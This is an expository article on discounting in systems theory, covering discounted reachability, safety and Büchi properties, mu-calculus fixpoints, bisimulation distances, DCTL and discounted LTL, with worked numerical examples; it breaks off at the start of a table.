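# Discounting in systems theory and the specification of long-running reactive systems

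## Reactive systems, specifications and discount factors

In systems theory, discounting is a way of grading a system that runs without a planned end. Early events in a run count for more than later ones, and the grade is a number, whereas classical methods return only true or false. Economists and game theorists had long discounted future payoffs this way before computer scientists proposed in 2003 to do the same when specifying and checking software and hardware. An event k steps ahead has weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

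Reactive systems interact with their environment indefinitely. A compiler writes a file and stops, so its user can judge it by that file. A web server or a flight controller has no final output, so an engineer has to judge it by its ongoing behaviour. A specification states what a system should do. For example, the specification of a server that handles one request at a time might have two clauses: the server must answer every request, and it must never enter an error state.

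### Models and properties

A transition system is a set of states together with the possible moves between them. Four states are enough to model the server: idle, waiting (a request has arrived but has not been answered), answering, and error. From idle, the server either stays idle or receives a request and moves to waiting. From waiting, it can stay there, move to answering, or crash into error. It returns to idle after answering, and it never leaves error. Each run of the server produces a trace, which is the infinite sequence of states it passes through, such as idle, waiting, waiting, answering, idle, and so on. A property is a set of traces, and a trace has the property if it belongs to the set.

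"Never enter error" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happen. Any trace that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. "Answer at least one request" is a reachability property, which requires the trace to reach a target state at some time. The clause about answering every request is a Büchi property, which requires a trace to visit a given set of states infinitely often. Here the set consists of idle and answering, the two states with no request outstanding. The server can get from waiting back to that set only by answering, so a trace keeps returning there exactly when every request gets its answer. No finite stretch of a trace can establish whether the property holds, because a request that has waited a thousand steps may still get its answer at the next one.

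All of these are omega-regular properties, meaning sets of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the server's specification is G ¬error together with G (waiting → F answering).

Verification checks whether every trace of the modeled system satisfies the specification. The server as described fails both clauses, because nothing prevents it from waiting forever or from crashing. Synthesis starts from the parts of the system that a designer can still decide and builds a controller whose choices guarantee that the specification is satisfied, if such a controller exists.

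Synthesis requires a model that separates the controller's choices from everyone else's, such as a two-player game. One player is the controller, and the other represents clients, the network and anything else the designer cannot control. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which a token moves along the edges of a graph forever and whoever owns the current vertex chooses the next edge. A strategy determines which edge a player takes after each possible history. The goal can be either a set of winning plays (qualitative) or a function that assigns each play a number (quantitative). Discounted specifications are quantitative.

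In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single agent chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. The server's scheduler might choose at each step between serving the request and doing maintenance, while chance determines whether a crash follows. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called a policy, and each step yields a numerical reward. Researchers count chance as half a player, so they call an MDP a "1½-player" game. Stochastic games have two players plus chance, and include transition systems and MDPs as special cases.

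### What a true-or-false verdict leaves out

Classical verification gives the same verdict on a server that answers its first request after one step and one that takes a million steps, because both satisfy "answer at least one request". De Alfaro, in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (2003), points out that a trace satisfies a reachability property even if it reaches the target long after any reasonable life expectancy of the system. Safety properties have a similar defect, because a system that stays safe for many times its expected lifetime before failing gets the same "false" as one that fails at once.

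Formally, the defect is that omega-regular properties are not continuous in the Cantor topology. This topology comes from defining the distance between two traces that first differ at position k as 2 to the power −k, so traces that agree for a long time are very close together. Suppose two runs of the server agree for a million steps, after which one crashes and the other never does. The distance between them is practically zero, yet only one satisfies the safety property.

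Adding probabilities does not remove the problem. De Alfaro uses a game in which two players simultaneously choose a bit each. If the bits match, the game moves to a goal state; otherwise, they choose again. Player 1 cannot force a match, but by flipping a fair coin each round he reaches the goal within k rounds with probability 1 − 2^(−k), and eventually with probability 1. The eventual probability would still be 1 if each round had a one-in-a-million chance of success. The starting state now has a numerical value, but each trace still counts as simply a success or a failure.

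An engineer could write a deadline into the specification, such as requiring an answer within 100 steps. This helps, but it only distinguishes answers that meet the deadline from those that miss it. An answer at step 1 still counts the same as one at step 100, and an answer at step 101 counts the same as no answer at all.

### The discounted sum

Discounting replaces the cliff with a slope. Let a trace earn rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per step. Its discounted sum is

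V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If a server receives a reward of 1 at its first answer and 0 at every other step, a trace whose first answer comes at step k is worth γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a server that answers after one step scores 0.99. One that takes a million steps scores about 10^(−4365), which is hardly distinguishable from the 0 of a server that never answers.

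If no reward exceeds M in size, the discounted sum is finite and its size is at most M/(1 − γ), by the formula for a geometric series. Without discounting, a server that receives a reward of 1 per answer forever has an infinite total whether it is quick or slow, so the total cannot rank the two. The mean payoff, which is the long-run average reward per step, is also finite, and it distinguishes a persistently quick server from a persistently slow one. However, no finite prefix of the run, such as a terrible first year, affects the mean payoff.

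Many authors multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ. Step k then has weight (1 − γ)γ^k, and the weights add up to 1. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) therefore describes the result as a weighted average of the stage payoffs, though that paper, like much of game theory, uses "discount factor" for 1 − γ. The scaling does not change any comparison between traces. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the scaled value does too, which makes it convenient to read as a degree of truth.

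The usual measure of how far ahead a given γ reaches is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The first n steps carry a share 1 − γ^n of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps; the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight, and the first five horizons, or 500 steps, carry more than 99 per cent. The half-life, the number of steps in which the weight halves, is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), roughly 0.69 times the horizon when γ is near 1.

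| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of an event 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | about 2 × 10^(−46) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

The last column shows that a difference in the discount factor small enough to look like rounding can greatly change the weighting. An event a thousand steps away has negligible weight at 0.99 but more than a third of full weight at 0.999.

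### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The same formula can be derived without assuming any preference for the present. Suppose that after every step a process ends with probability 1 − γ and continues with probability γ, regardless of what has happened so far. To reach step k, it must continue k times, which has probability γ^k. The expected reward from step k is therefore γ^k times r_k, and summing over all k gives the discounted sum. An undiscounted total over a random lifetime thus has the same expectation as a discounted total over an endless run. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) states this identity for MDPs, where the lifetime follows a geometric distribution.

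One can build the stopping into the model by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to a new absorbing state with zero reward. Each policy's expected total reward in the new model equals its expected discounted reward in the original, so the best policy is the same in both.

The normalised sum can also be interpreted as the expected payment in a game that stops at random. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, consider a game in which a player receives only the reward of the state where play stops. Play stops at step k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, so the expected payment equals the normalised sum. They remark that the economic interpretation, in which money now is worth more than money later, gives the factor 1 − γ no clear meaning.

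The stopping view also explains the measures in the table. A process that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step has an average lifetime of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the effective horizon, and its median lifetime is the half-life, up to rounding. An engineer who sets γ = 0.99 for a server that takes one step per second is evaluating it as though it would last 100 seconds on average. At the same rate, a machine with an expected life of five years would need a γ of about 1 − 6 × 10^(−9). Because the horizon is measured in steps, the same γ gives a shorter horizon in seconds when each step takes less time.

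The derivation requires that the chance of stopping not depend on what the system does, a condition that real systems often break. A server under heavy load, for example, crashes more often than an idle one. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may misrepresent termination that depends on states or actions. The remedy is to let the stopping probability vary, an idea that *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) credits to the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Gimbert and Zielonka accordingly give each state its own discount factor. A single γ remains the common choice because it is simple.

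Dewanto and Gallagher also distinguish environments where γ describes something real, such as a known failure rate or an interest rate, from those where someone has simply chosen it. The interest rate corresponding to γ is (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99. Where the environment has neither rate, γ is a parameter of the specification, and changing it can change which policy is optimal.

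### From stochastic games to systems theory

The stopping version came first. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players repeatedly choose moves at the same time. Their moves and the current position determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next position. Shapley's payoff was the plain sum of these payments, as Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012) recount in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*. To make that sum well defined, he required the game to have some chance of ending after every pair of moves in every position. He then observed that one could equally let the game run forever and multiply a payment at time t by γ^t.

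The requirement bounds both the expected total payment and the contribution of later rounds. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, writes s for the smallest stopping probability and M for the largest payment. The expected total is then at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which is M/s, and the rounds after the first t contribute at most (1 − s)^t M/s. With M = 1 and s = 0.01, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, play beyond round 917 can change the expected total by at most 0.01.

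Shapley used the same shrinking to prove that every such game has a value, a payment that each player can secure on average against the other. The proof starts with any guess at the values of the positions. It then replaces the guess for each position with the value of a one-round game, in which the players receive the immediate payment plus the guessed value of the position they reach. One round of replacement cuts the largest gap between two different sets of guesses to at most 1 − s times what it was, so repetition drives all guesses to a single solution. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

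Games with no chance of stopping are much harder to analyse. Gillette's 1957 paper, "Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities" (title as listed in Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*), scored endless play by its long-run average. One of his examples, the Big Match, has only three positions, yet for years nobody knew whether it had a value. Mertens and Neyman settled the general case in 1981. Hansen and colleagues note that players may need strategies that depend on the history of play, and that even these can in general only come close to the value.

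For a single decision maker, Richard Bellman studied the discounted criterion in 1957 and Ronald Howard studied the average criterion in 1960. David Blackwell connected the two in 1962 by looking for policies that are optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1.

*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) traces the use of discounting in program correctness to *Discounting the future in systems theory* (De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2003). The 2003 paper argued that for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". This is easier to accept for a server due to be replaced next year than for a system where a fault does its worst damage late. The paper defined discounted versions of the omega-regular properties and gave algorithms to compute their values. It also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether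 two states behave alike with a numerical distance between them.

It also claimed two mathematical benefits. First, one can compute the values to any desired precision, on the model of the shrinking in Shapley's proof. Second, the values are robust, meaning that a small change in the system causes only a small change in the value. Two-valued logic lacks this robustness, which was the starting point for De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues when they later applied discounting to temporal logic. If the server's crash probability is zero, it avoids the error state with probability 1. If it instead crashes with probability 10^(−12) at each step, a crash is certain over an endless run, and the probability of avoiding error falls to 0, although no test could have told the two servers apart. With γ = 0.99, the chance that a crash comes before the process stops is about 10^(−10), so the grade hardly changes.

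It is fairly obvious what to discount for reachability and safety, since each has one decisive moment, which is the arrival at the target for reachability and the first error for safety. A Büchi property has no such moment, and De Alfaro lists several candidates, including the time until the first visit to the set, the number of visits, and the time until the second visit. These candidates rank traces differently.

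## Discounted properties defined as fixpoints

For reachability and safety, the discounted value depends only on when, if ever, a trace first reaches the target or leaves the safe set. With discount factor γ, a trace that first reaches the target at step k has value γ^k, and one that never reaches it has value 0. A trace that first leaves the safe set at step k has value 1 − γ^k, and one that never leaves has value 1. With γ = 0.99, a server that first enters its error state at step 10 has a safety value of 0.10. The value is 0.63 if the error comes at step 100 and 0.99996 if it comes at step 1,000.

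Unlike the classical properties, these values are continuous, so traces that agree for a long time have nearly equal values. If two traces agree on every position before k and the decisive event happens before k, their values are equal. If it has not happened by then, both reachability values lie between 0 and γ^k, so they differ by at most γ^k. The same bound holds for safety.

### Several versions of one Büchi property

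Let B be the set that a Büchi property requires a trace to visit infinitely often, and let γ = 0.9. One trace visits B at steps 1 and 50 and never again. Another enters B at step 5 and stays there forever. Three reasonable scores give these traces the following values.

| Score | In B at steps 1 and 50 only | In B from step 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| γ to the power of the first visit's position | 0.90 | 0.59 |
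| γ to the power of the second visit's position | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| Discounted sum of visits, times 1 − γ | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Only the trace in the right-hand column has the Büchi property, yet scoring by the first visit ranks it below the other. No score of this kind can track the property perfectly at a fixed γ, because a discounted value depends almost entirely on the beginning of a trace, and whether the trace visits B infinitely often depends only on its tail.

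### Discounting a single step

De Alfaro and colleagues let the formula determine the score instead of picking one of these scores themselves. They put the discount into the one-step operator from which verification algorithms build up every omega-regular property.

That operator belongs to the mu-calculus, a logic that describes sets of states as solutions of equations. For a set X of states in a game, let pre(X) be the states from which the controller can force the game into X in one step. The set R of states from which it can force the game to a target T, sooner or later, satisfies

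R = T ∪ pre(R)

because a state belongs to R if it is already in T or if the controller can move from it into R. An algorithm can solve the equation by starting with R = T and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, R contains the states from which the controller can force a visit to T within k steps.

The equation can have more than one solution. For example, if a state outside T has only a loop back to itself, the equation holds whether or not R includes that state. Reachability should exclude it, since the loop never leads to T, and the least solution (written μ) does. For safety, the equation is R = T ∩ pre(R), where T is now the set of safe states. A safe state that loops forever should be included, so safety requires the greatest solution (written ν).

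To get from sets to numbers, one gives each state a value between 0 and 1 in place of membership or non-membership. Union becomes the maximum, intersection becomes the minimum, and pre(x) becomes the highest expected value of x after one step that the controller can guarantee. With these changes alone, the reachability equation yields the probability of reaching T. De Alfaro then replaces pre with two discounted operators:

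- γ · pre(x), for reachability
- (1 − γ) + γ · pre(x), for safety

Discounted reachability is the formula μx.(T ∨ γ · pre(x)), and discounted safety is νx.(T ∧ ((1 − γ) + γ · pre(x))). Here T is 1 on states in the set T and 0 elsewhere, ∨ is the maximum, and ∧ is the minimum.

Working backwards along a trace shows that the formulas produce the values above. If the trace reaches the target at step 3, the value is 1 at step 3, γ at step 2, γ² at step 1, and γ³ at the start. If the trace leaves the safe set at step 3, the safety value is 0 at step 3, 1 − γ at step 2, (1 − γ) + γ(1 − γ) = 1 − γ² at step 1, and 1 − γ³ at the start.

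The extra 1 − γ in the safety operator makes sense if γ is the chance that the process continues. When a process stops before reaching its target, it has failed to reach it and earns 0. When it stops before any failure, it has been safe all its life and earns 1. The term also follows from negation. Suppose player 1 wants to reach T and player 2 wants to keep the game out of it, and write pre₁ and pre₂ for their operators. Then

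1 − γ · pre₁(x) = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − pre₁(x)) = (1 − γ) + γ · pre₂(1 − x)

The last step uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the most player 1 can guarantee and the most player 2 can guarantee for the complementary payoff add up to 1. A calculus with negation that contains one of the operators must therefore contain the other.

The Büchi property combines them. The value of a state is γ₁ · pre(x) outside B and (1 − γ₂) + γ₂ · pre(x) inside B. If the two discount factors are equal, each visit to B at step k contributes (1 − γ)γ^k, which is the last score in the table. If they differ, the result can change drastically. For example, a trace that starts in B and returns to it at every other step has value (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂). This is about 0.99 when γ₁ = 0.999 and γ₂ = 0.9, and about 0.01 when the two factors are swapped.

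Both answers make sense. The alternating trace visits B infinitely often, but it never stays in B for good, which is the stronger requirement known as co-Büchi. The formula approaches one property or the other depending on which factor goes to 1 first. The calculus defines each candidate for a discounted Büchi property precisely and provides a way to compute it, but it doesn't determine which one is correct, so the engineer still has to choose.

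### Why the solution is unique

Let F(x) be the right-hand side of the reachability equation, the maximum of T and γ · pre(x). As in Shapley's proof, one discounted step reduces the largest gap between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, because pre only averages and optimises over the guessed values. Taking the maximum with T cannot widen the gap, since T is the same for both guesses, so F is a contraction.

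By Banach's fixpoint theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixpoint, and iteration from any starting guess converges to it. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, the error after n rounds is at most γ^n. Reducing the error below 0.001 takes at most 66 rounds for γ = 0.9, 688 for γ = 0.99 and 6,905 for γ = 0.999. This bound on the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon.

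Uniqueness also makes the least fixpoint μ and the greatest fixpoint ν equal. For the state that loops outside the target, every value solves the undiscounted equation x = x, but only 0 solves x = γx. For the state that loops inside the safe set, only 1 solves x = (1 − γ) + γx. The discounted equation thus determines the value of an endless loop without a choice between μ and ν, and de Alfaro uses a single symbol for both. The condition for uniqueness is that every variable be guarded, meaning that a discounted pre stands between the variable and the fixpoint symbol that introduces it. In μx.(T ∨ x), x is unguarded, and any x that is at least T solves the equation.

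### The bit-matching game

In de Alfaro's bit-matching game, let v be the discounted value of the starting state for player 1, who wants a match. The goal has value 1. After one round player 1 has either 1 or v, and with fair coins on both sides each has probability 1/2. Neither player can do better by favouring one bit, so

v = γ(1 + v)/2, which gives v = γ/(2 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the value is about 0.82. Iteration from 0 gives 0.45, 0.65, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.80 in the first five rounds.

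The undiscounted value is 1, and discounting lowers it by 0.18 because a match takes time to occur. With a one-in-a-million chance of a match in each round, the discounted value would fall to about 0.000009.

The game also shows what discounted values add to a true-or-false analysis. In the Boolean setting neither player wins, because player 1 cannot guarantee a match on every trace and player 2 cannot guarantee that every trace avoids the goal. In the discounted setting, player 1 has a value of 0.82 and player 2 has a safety value of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

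### Values of traces and values of games

One can evaluate the same formula on a single trace or on a whole game. On a trace, each position has one successor, so pre(x) is the value at the next position, and the result is a number for the trace. De Alfaro calls this the linear semantics and uses it to define discounted properties. On a game, pre(x) depends on the players' choices and chance, and the result is a number for each state. This is the branching semantics, which gives the algorithm.

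An engineer wants the algorithm to compute the highest expected trace value that the controller can guarantee. It does so for reachability and safety, but for other formulas the computed value can differ from the guaranteed one, as a three-state example without discounting shows. An opponent controls the moves. In state s, the opponent can stay or go to t. From t, the game moves to u and remains there forever. Let B = {s, u}. Every trace eventually stays in B forever, either by never leaving s or by passing through t to u.

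On a trace, the formula μx.(pre(x) ∨ νy.(B ∧ pre(y))) means "eventually always in B", so every trace from s satisfies it. On the game, however, it is false at s. The inner part holds only when the controller can guarantee that the game will stay in B forever, and while the game is in s the opponent can still go to t. Moving both fixpoint symbols to the front gives μx.νy.((¬B ∧ pre(x)) ∨ (B ∧ pre(y))), which has the same meaning on traces and is true at s.

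De Alfaro's main theorem on discounted properties covers these repaired formulas, which are called strongly deterministic. All their fixpoint symbols are at the front, "and" only joins a condition on the current state to the rest, and pre applies only to variables or to alternatives between variables. If such a formula contains only one player's discounted operators, its value on a game equals the best expected trace value that this player can guarantee. Optimising step by step at each state therefore gives the same result as optimising over entire strategies. The standard solution formulas for parity games have this form, and every omega-regular property reduces to a parity game.

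This approach makes discounted properties harder to read, because each is defined only by its formula. To see what a nested formula rewards, a reader has to unfold it along traces, as above for Büchi. Discounted versions of linear temporal logic instead put the discount on operators such as "eventually".

*Model Checking Games for the Quantitative µ-Calculus* (Fischer, Grädel and Kaiser, 2008) criticises quantitative logics more generally for ad hoc definitions that lose the clean theory of the two-valued ones. Its calculus separates discounts from the one-step operators and lets values run from 0 to infinity. Negation turns a value v into 1/v, and the paper proves that no other negation keeps the usual dualities between the operators. "Some successor" multiplies by the discount factor on the edge, and "every successor" divides by it. These definitions recover a full correspondence between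 formulas and games, but the factors may exceed 1, so the contraction argument no longer applies. Players may need infinite memory to come close to the value, because one player has to repeat a loop as often as the opponent repeated an earlier one to make up for the accumulated discounts.

### Robustness

A chain with two states is enough to show how discounting makes a specification robust. At each step the system fails with probability ε and otherwise stays in its safe state, and failure is permanent. As with the crashing server, the undiscounted probability of staying safe drops from 1 to 0 as soon as ε is positive. The discounted safety value v of the safe state satisfies

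v = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − ε)v, so v = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 this is 0.01/0.01099, or about 0.91. The formula is continuous in ε and tends to 1 as ε tends to 0.

| Failure probability per step | Undiscounted | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 |
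| 0.1 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.092 | 0.010 |

If we interpret γ as the probability of continuing, v is the probability that the process stops before it fails. It is close to one half when ε equals 1 − γ, so that the mean time to failure equals the effective horizon. Near ε = 0, v falls at a rate of γ/(1 − γ), roughly the horizon, per unit of ε. The effect of an error in the estimated failure rate therefore depends on the horizon. An error of 0.001 barely changes v at γ = 0.9 but can halve it at γ = 0.999. A low γ makes v more robust, but v then hardly differs between a system that fails once in a thousand steps and one that never fails.

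### A distance between states

Classical theory compares states by bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they agree on all the basic predicates and each can match the other's moves, step after step. This too is a yes-or-no relation, and a tiny difference in one transition probability is enough to make two states no longer bisimilar.

The discounted bisimulation distance d(s, t) is a number between 0 and 1. If some predicate is true at one of the two states and false at the other, the distance is 1. Otherwise, the distance is calculated by looking one step ahead, using every assignment k of numbers to states in which any two states differ by no more than their own distance. It is γ times the largest difference between pre(k) at s and pre(k) at t over all such k. This is again a fixpoint equation, since d appears on both sides.

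Compare the chain above with an otherwise identical one that never fails. Their safe states look alike now, and after one step they either still look alike or, with probability ε, differ completely. Hence

d = γ((1 − ε)d + ε), so d = γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the distance between the two systems is 0.09, exactly the difference between their safety values of 1 and 0.91. With γ = 1, the distance would be 1 for every positive ε, the same as if the systems had nothing in common.

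The match with the safety values is an instance of a theorem. The distance between two states equals the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between their values over all discounted mu-calculus formulas that use the given predicates and discount factors no greater than γ. An engineer who replaces a component with one at distance 0.09 therefore knows, without listing these specifications in advance, that the value of each will change by at most 0.09.

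The bound does not extend to discounted sums of rewards. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Game Metrics*, give a counterexample with γ = 0.9. One state has reward 2 and leads to a state with reward 5 forever. Another has reward 2.1 and leads to a state with reward 8 forever. For numerical rewards, the distance is the larger of the present difference, 0.1, and the discounted future difference, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The normalised discounted sums differ by more, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.71, because the distance takes a maximum while the sum adds present and future rewards. The undiscounted distance, which is 3 in this example, does bound the difference in discounted sums for every γ, and in long-run averages as well. A variant of the discounted distance that adds the present and future differences also bounds the difference in discounted sums.

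Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that the same pairs of states have distance 0 with and without discounting. Discounting affects only how far apart distinguishable states are, so one algorithm finds the equivalent states for every discount factor. For MDPs and turn-based games with n states and a fixed number of moves, their algorithm takes O(n⁴) time. The best earlier method for MDPs took O(n⁹ log n).

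### Discounted CTL

Few engineers write specifications in the mu-calculus. Computation tree logic (CTL) is easier to read. It combines a quantifier over futures, E for "some" or A for "all", with a temporal operator such as the F and G of LTL. For instance, AG safe means the system is safe at every step of every possible future. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003), in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties*, turned CTL into a quantitative logic called DCTL. Jansen, in *More Or Less True*, motivates DCTL with software testing, where developers repair an error found in the third test but may just add one found after ten thousand successful tests to the list of known bugs.

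In DCTL even the basic predicates can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the water level in a tank or the share of a server's functions that work. "And" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, negation turns v into 1 − v, and a further operator forms weighted averages of two formulas. On a trace where a predicate q has the values q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, the temporal operators have these values:

| Operator | Value on the trace |
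|---|---|
| F q (discounted maximum) | the largest of the numbers γ^i · q_i |
| G q (discounted minimum) | the smallest of the numbers 1 − γ^i(1 − q_i) |
| △q (discounted average) | (1 − γ)(q₀ + γq₁ + γ²q₂ + …) |

The average, △, has no counterpart in CTL. Suppose a server works fully except at step 100, when half its functions fail. With γ = 0.99, G gives 0.82 and △ gives 0.998. If the fault instead lasted forever from step 100, both would give 0.82. G depends on how bad the worst moment was and when it came, while △ also depends on how long the fault lasted.

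In a transition system, E selects the trace with the highest value and A selects the one with the lowest. In an MDP, they select the policies with the highest and lowest expected value.

### Observing and controlling

DCTL has two semantics. The path semantics computes the value of F, G or △ on each whole trace and then takes the expectation. The fixpoint semantics translates a formula into the discounted mu-calculus, so that EF q becomes the solution of x = q ∨ γ · pre(x). For classical CTL, the two semantics always agree.

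De Alfaro and colleagues use a three-state Markov chain to show that the path and fixpoint semantics of DCTL can disagree. The starting state has q = 0.2. From there the chain moves with equal probability to a state where q = 1 or to one where q = 0, and it remains there. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8. Under the path semantics, the discounted maximum of q is 0.8 for half the traces and 0.2, from the starting state, for the other half, so the value of EF q is their average, 0.5. Under the fixpoint semantics, the value of EF q is the larger of 0.2 and 0.8 × (1 + 0)/2, which is 0.4.

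The values differ because the path semantics averages maxima, while the fixpoint semantics takes a maximum of averages. They would differ even without discounting (γ = 1), at 0.6 and 0.5 respectively.

De Alfaro and colleagues describe the path semantics as observing and the fixpoint semantics as controlling. An observer monitoring the water level in a tank wants the expected highest level, and can read off the maximum afterwards. A controller, such as someone who will receive a retirement bonus of q on the day they retire, must decide each day whether to stop or continue, without knowing what comes next. In the example, this person gives up the certain 0.2 for an even chance of 0.8, and cannot return to the 0.2 if the gamble fails. The path semantics therefore suits describing what a system does, while the fixpoint semantics suits control, where reaching a good state is useful only if the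 controller can recognise it and stop there.

The two coincide on all transition systems, which have no probabilities to average over. They also coincide for △ applied to a predicate, and for formulas without nested path quantifiers on MDPs whose predicates are all true or false. Nesting matters because the inner formula produces fractional values, which the outer operator treats like a fractional predicate.

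### How far the robustness of DCTL extends

To state robustness for DCTL, de Alfaro and colleagues measure the distance between two models with the same states as the largest difference in any predicate's value or in the transition probabilities of matched moves. For the fixpoint semantics with discount factors below 1, they prove that for every tolerance there is a distance within which two models give every DCTL formula the same value up to that tolerance. For the path semantics, they prove this only for sets of formulas with bounded nesting depth.

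Their counterexample for unlimited nesting is a chain that moves from its starting state to a good state with probability ε and to a bad state otherwise, then stays there. The predicate r is 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere. The nested formula applies EF to r, then to the result, and so on. The first application gives the starting state the value γε. In the second, traces that end in the bad state have a maximum of γε, the value of their first state, while traces that reach the good state have a maximum of γ. After n applications, the starting state has the value γ(1 − (1 − ε)^n). They calculate with γ = 1, but the value also grows with n when γ is below 1. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.001 after one application, 0.09 after a hundred and 0.63 after a thousand. With ε = 0, it is always 0, so with enough nesting an arbitrarily small change in ε can move the value from 0 almost to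 γ. Under the fixpoint semantics, the value stays at γε however many times EF is applied.

Hand-written specifications rarely nest more than a few levels deep, so the restriction matters mainly for machine-generated formulas.

### Model checking DCTL

Model checking a DCTL formula means computing its value at every state of a given model. The algorithms work outwards from the innermost subformulas, computing the values of each subformula and then replacing it with a new predicate.

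On a transition system with n states, iteration for F and G reaches the exact answer within n rounds, because a trace attains its best discounted value before it has to repeat a state. For △, an optimal trace follows a path to a cycle and then repeats the cycle forever. The algorithm finds the best cycle through each state, then uses a discounted version of the Bellman–Ford shortest-path method to find the best way to reach one.

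On a Markov chain, computing △ requires only solving a system of linear equations. Computing F under the path semantics is harder. The algorithm orders the states by their value of q and exploits the fact that a state with a higher q helps only if the chain reaches it soon enough. With γ = 0.9, a trace that starts at q = 0.5 can gain from a state with q = 1 only within 6 steps, since 0.9⁷ is less than 0.5. The algorithm computes the probabilities of reaching better states before their cutoffs. States with q = 0, which have no cutoff, need a separate linear system.

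In an MDP, the best policy for EF under the path semantics may need memory. Suppose one action leads to q = 1 or q = 0 with equal probability, and another always leads to q = 0.8, with γ = 1 for simplicity. If the trace has already passed a state with q = 0.8, the first action is better, because it either yields 1 or leaves the maximum at 0.8, for an average of 0.9. If q has never been above 0, the first action yields only 0.5 on average, so the second is better. The policy needs to track only the highest value so far, which the algorithm divides by γ at each step to keep it comparable with current values. Once this number reaches 1, no later value can exceed it, so there are finitely many cases, which the algorithm can solve by linear programming.

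| Model | Time to compute a formula's value, according to de Alfaro and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Transition system | of order n² × transitions × formula length |
| Markov chain | polynomial in the model and the formula, counting each arithmetic operation as one step |
| MDP | polynomial in the model, exponential in the formula |

The complexity for MDPs is exponential because each nested operator can produce values with polynomially more digits than the last, and this growth compounds over many levels of nesting.

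The result for MDPs, which comes from the 2003 technical report, needs some caution because Jansen later cites a weaker bound from DCTL's inventors. That bound is nondeterministic polynomial time in the size of the model for the fixpoint semantics. Jansen's algorithm for the path semantics covers only systems without choices, and Jansen describes the discrete-time case as limited in the same way. One plausible reason for the weaker bound is that AF under the fixpoint semantics resembles a two-player game, in which one player decides when to stop and the other chooses a policy to keep the value low.

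Jansen's own contribution is to extend DCTL to continuous time, where steps take random amounts of time and an event at time t has weight e^(−rt) for a discount rate r. Adding self-loops to the model gives every state the same average number of steps per unit of time, E. The fixpoint semantics then reduces to the discrete-time one with γ = E/(E + r). For a server that averages 10 steps per second and a discount rate of 0.1 per second, γ is about 0.990. If the server were ten times as fast, γ would rise to about 0.999, so the horizon would stay at about ten seconds.

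## Discounted linear temporal logic and its model checking

DCTL describes branching futures, but many requirements concern single traces, and engineers tend to write those in LTL. *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic* (Faella, Legay and Stoelinga, 2008) presents a quantitative LTL whose formulas take values between 0 and 1. These values come from the system, so if a tank's water level is always 0.3 or 0.7, every formula about it has the value 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, however long anything takes. The paper left model checking with discounted operators as an open problem. Discounting makes model checking harder because delay alone produces infinitely many values (γ, γ², γ³ and so on), even when every basic predicate is either true or false.

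*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) solves the threshold problem for a discounted LTL, where the task is to decide whether a system's value is at least a given number v. The logic adds a discounted "until" to all the ordinary LTL operators, so a single formula can reward speed in one place and accept any finite delay in another.

### The operators and their values

In LTL, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds at some time and φ holds at every step before it. "Eventually ψ" is True U ψ. The discounted version, U_η, has a discount function η, where η(i) is the weight of an event i steps ahead. η can be any strictly decreasing function that has values between 0 and 1 and tends to 0. The usual choice is γ^i, but 1/(i + 1) also qualifies. One formula can use several discount functions.

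| Formula | Value on a trace |
|---|---|
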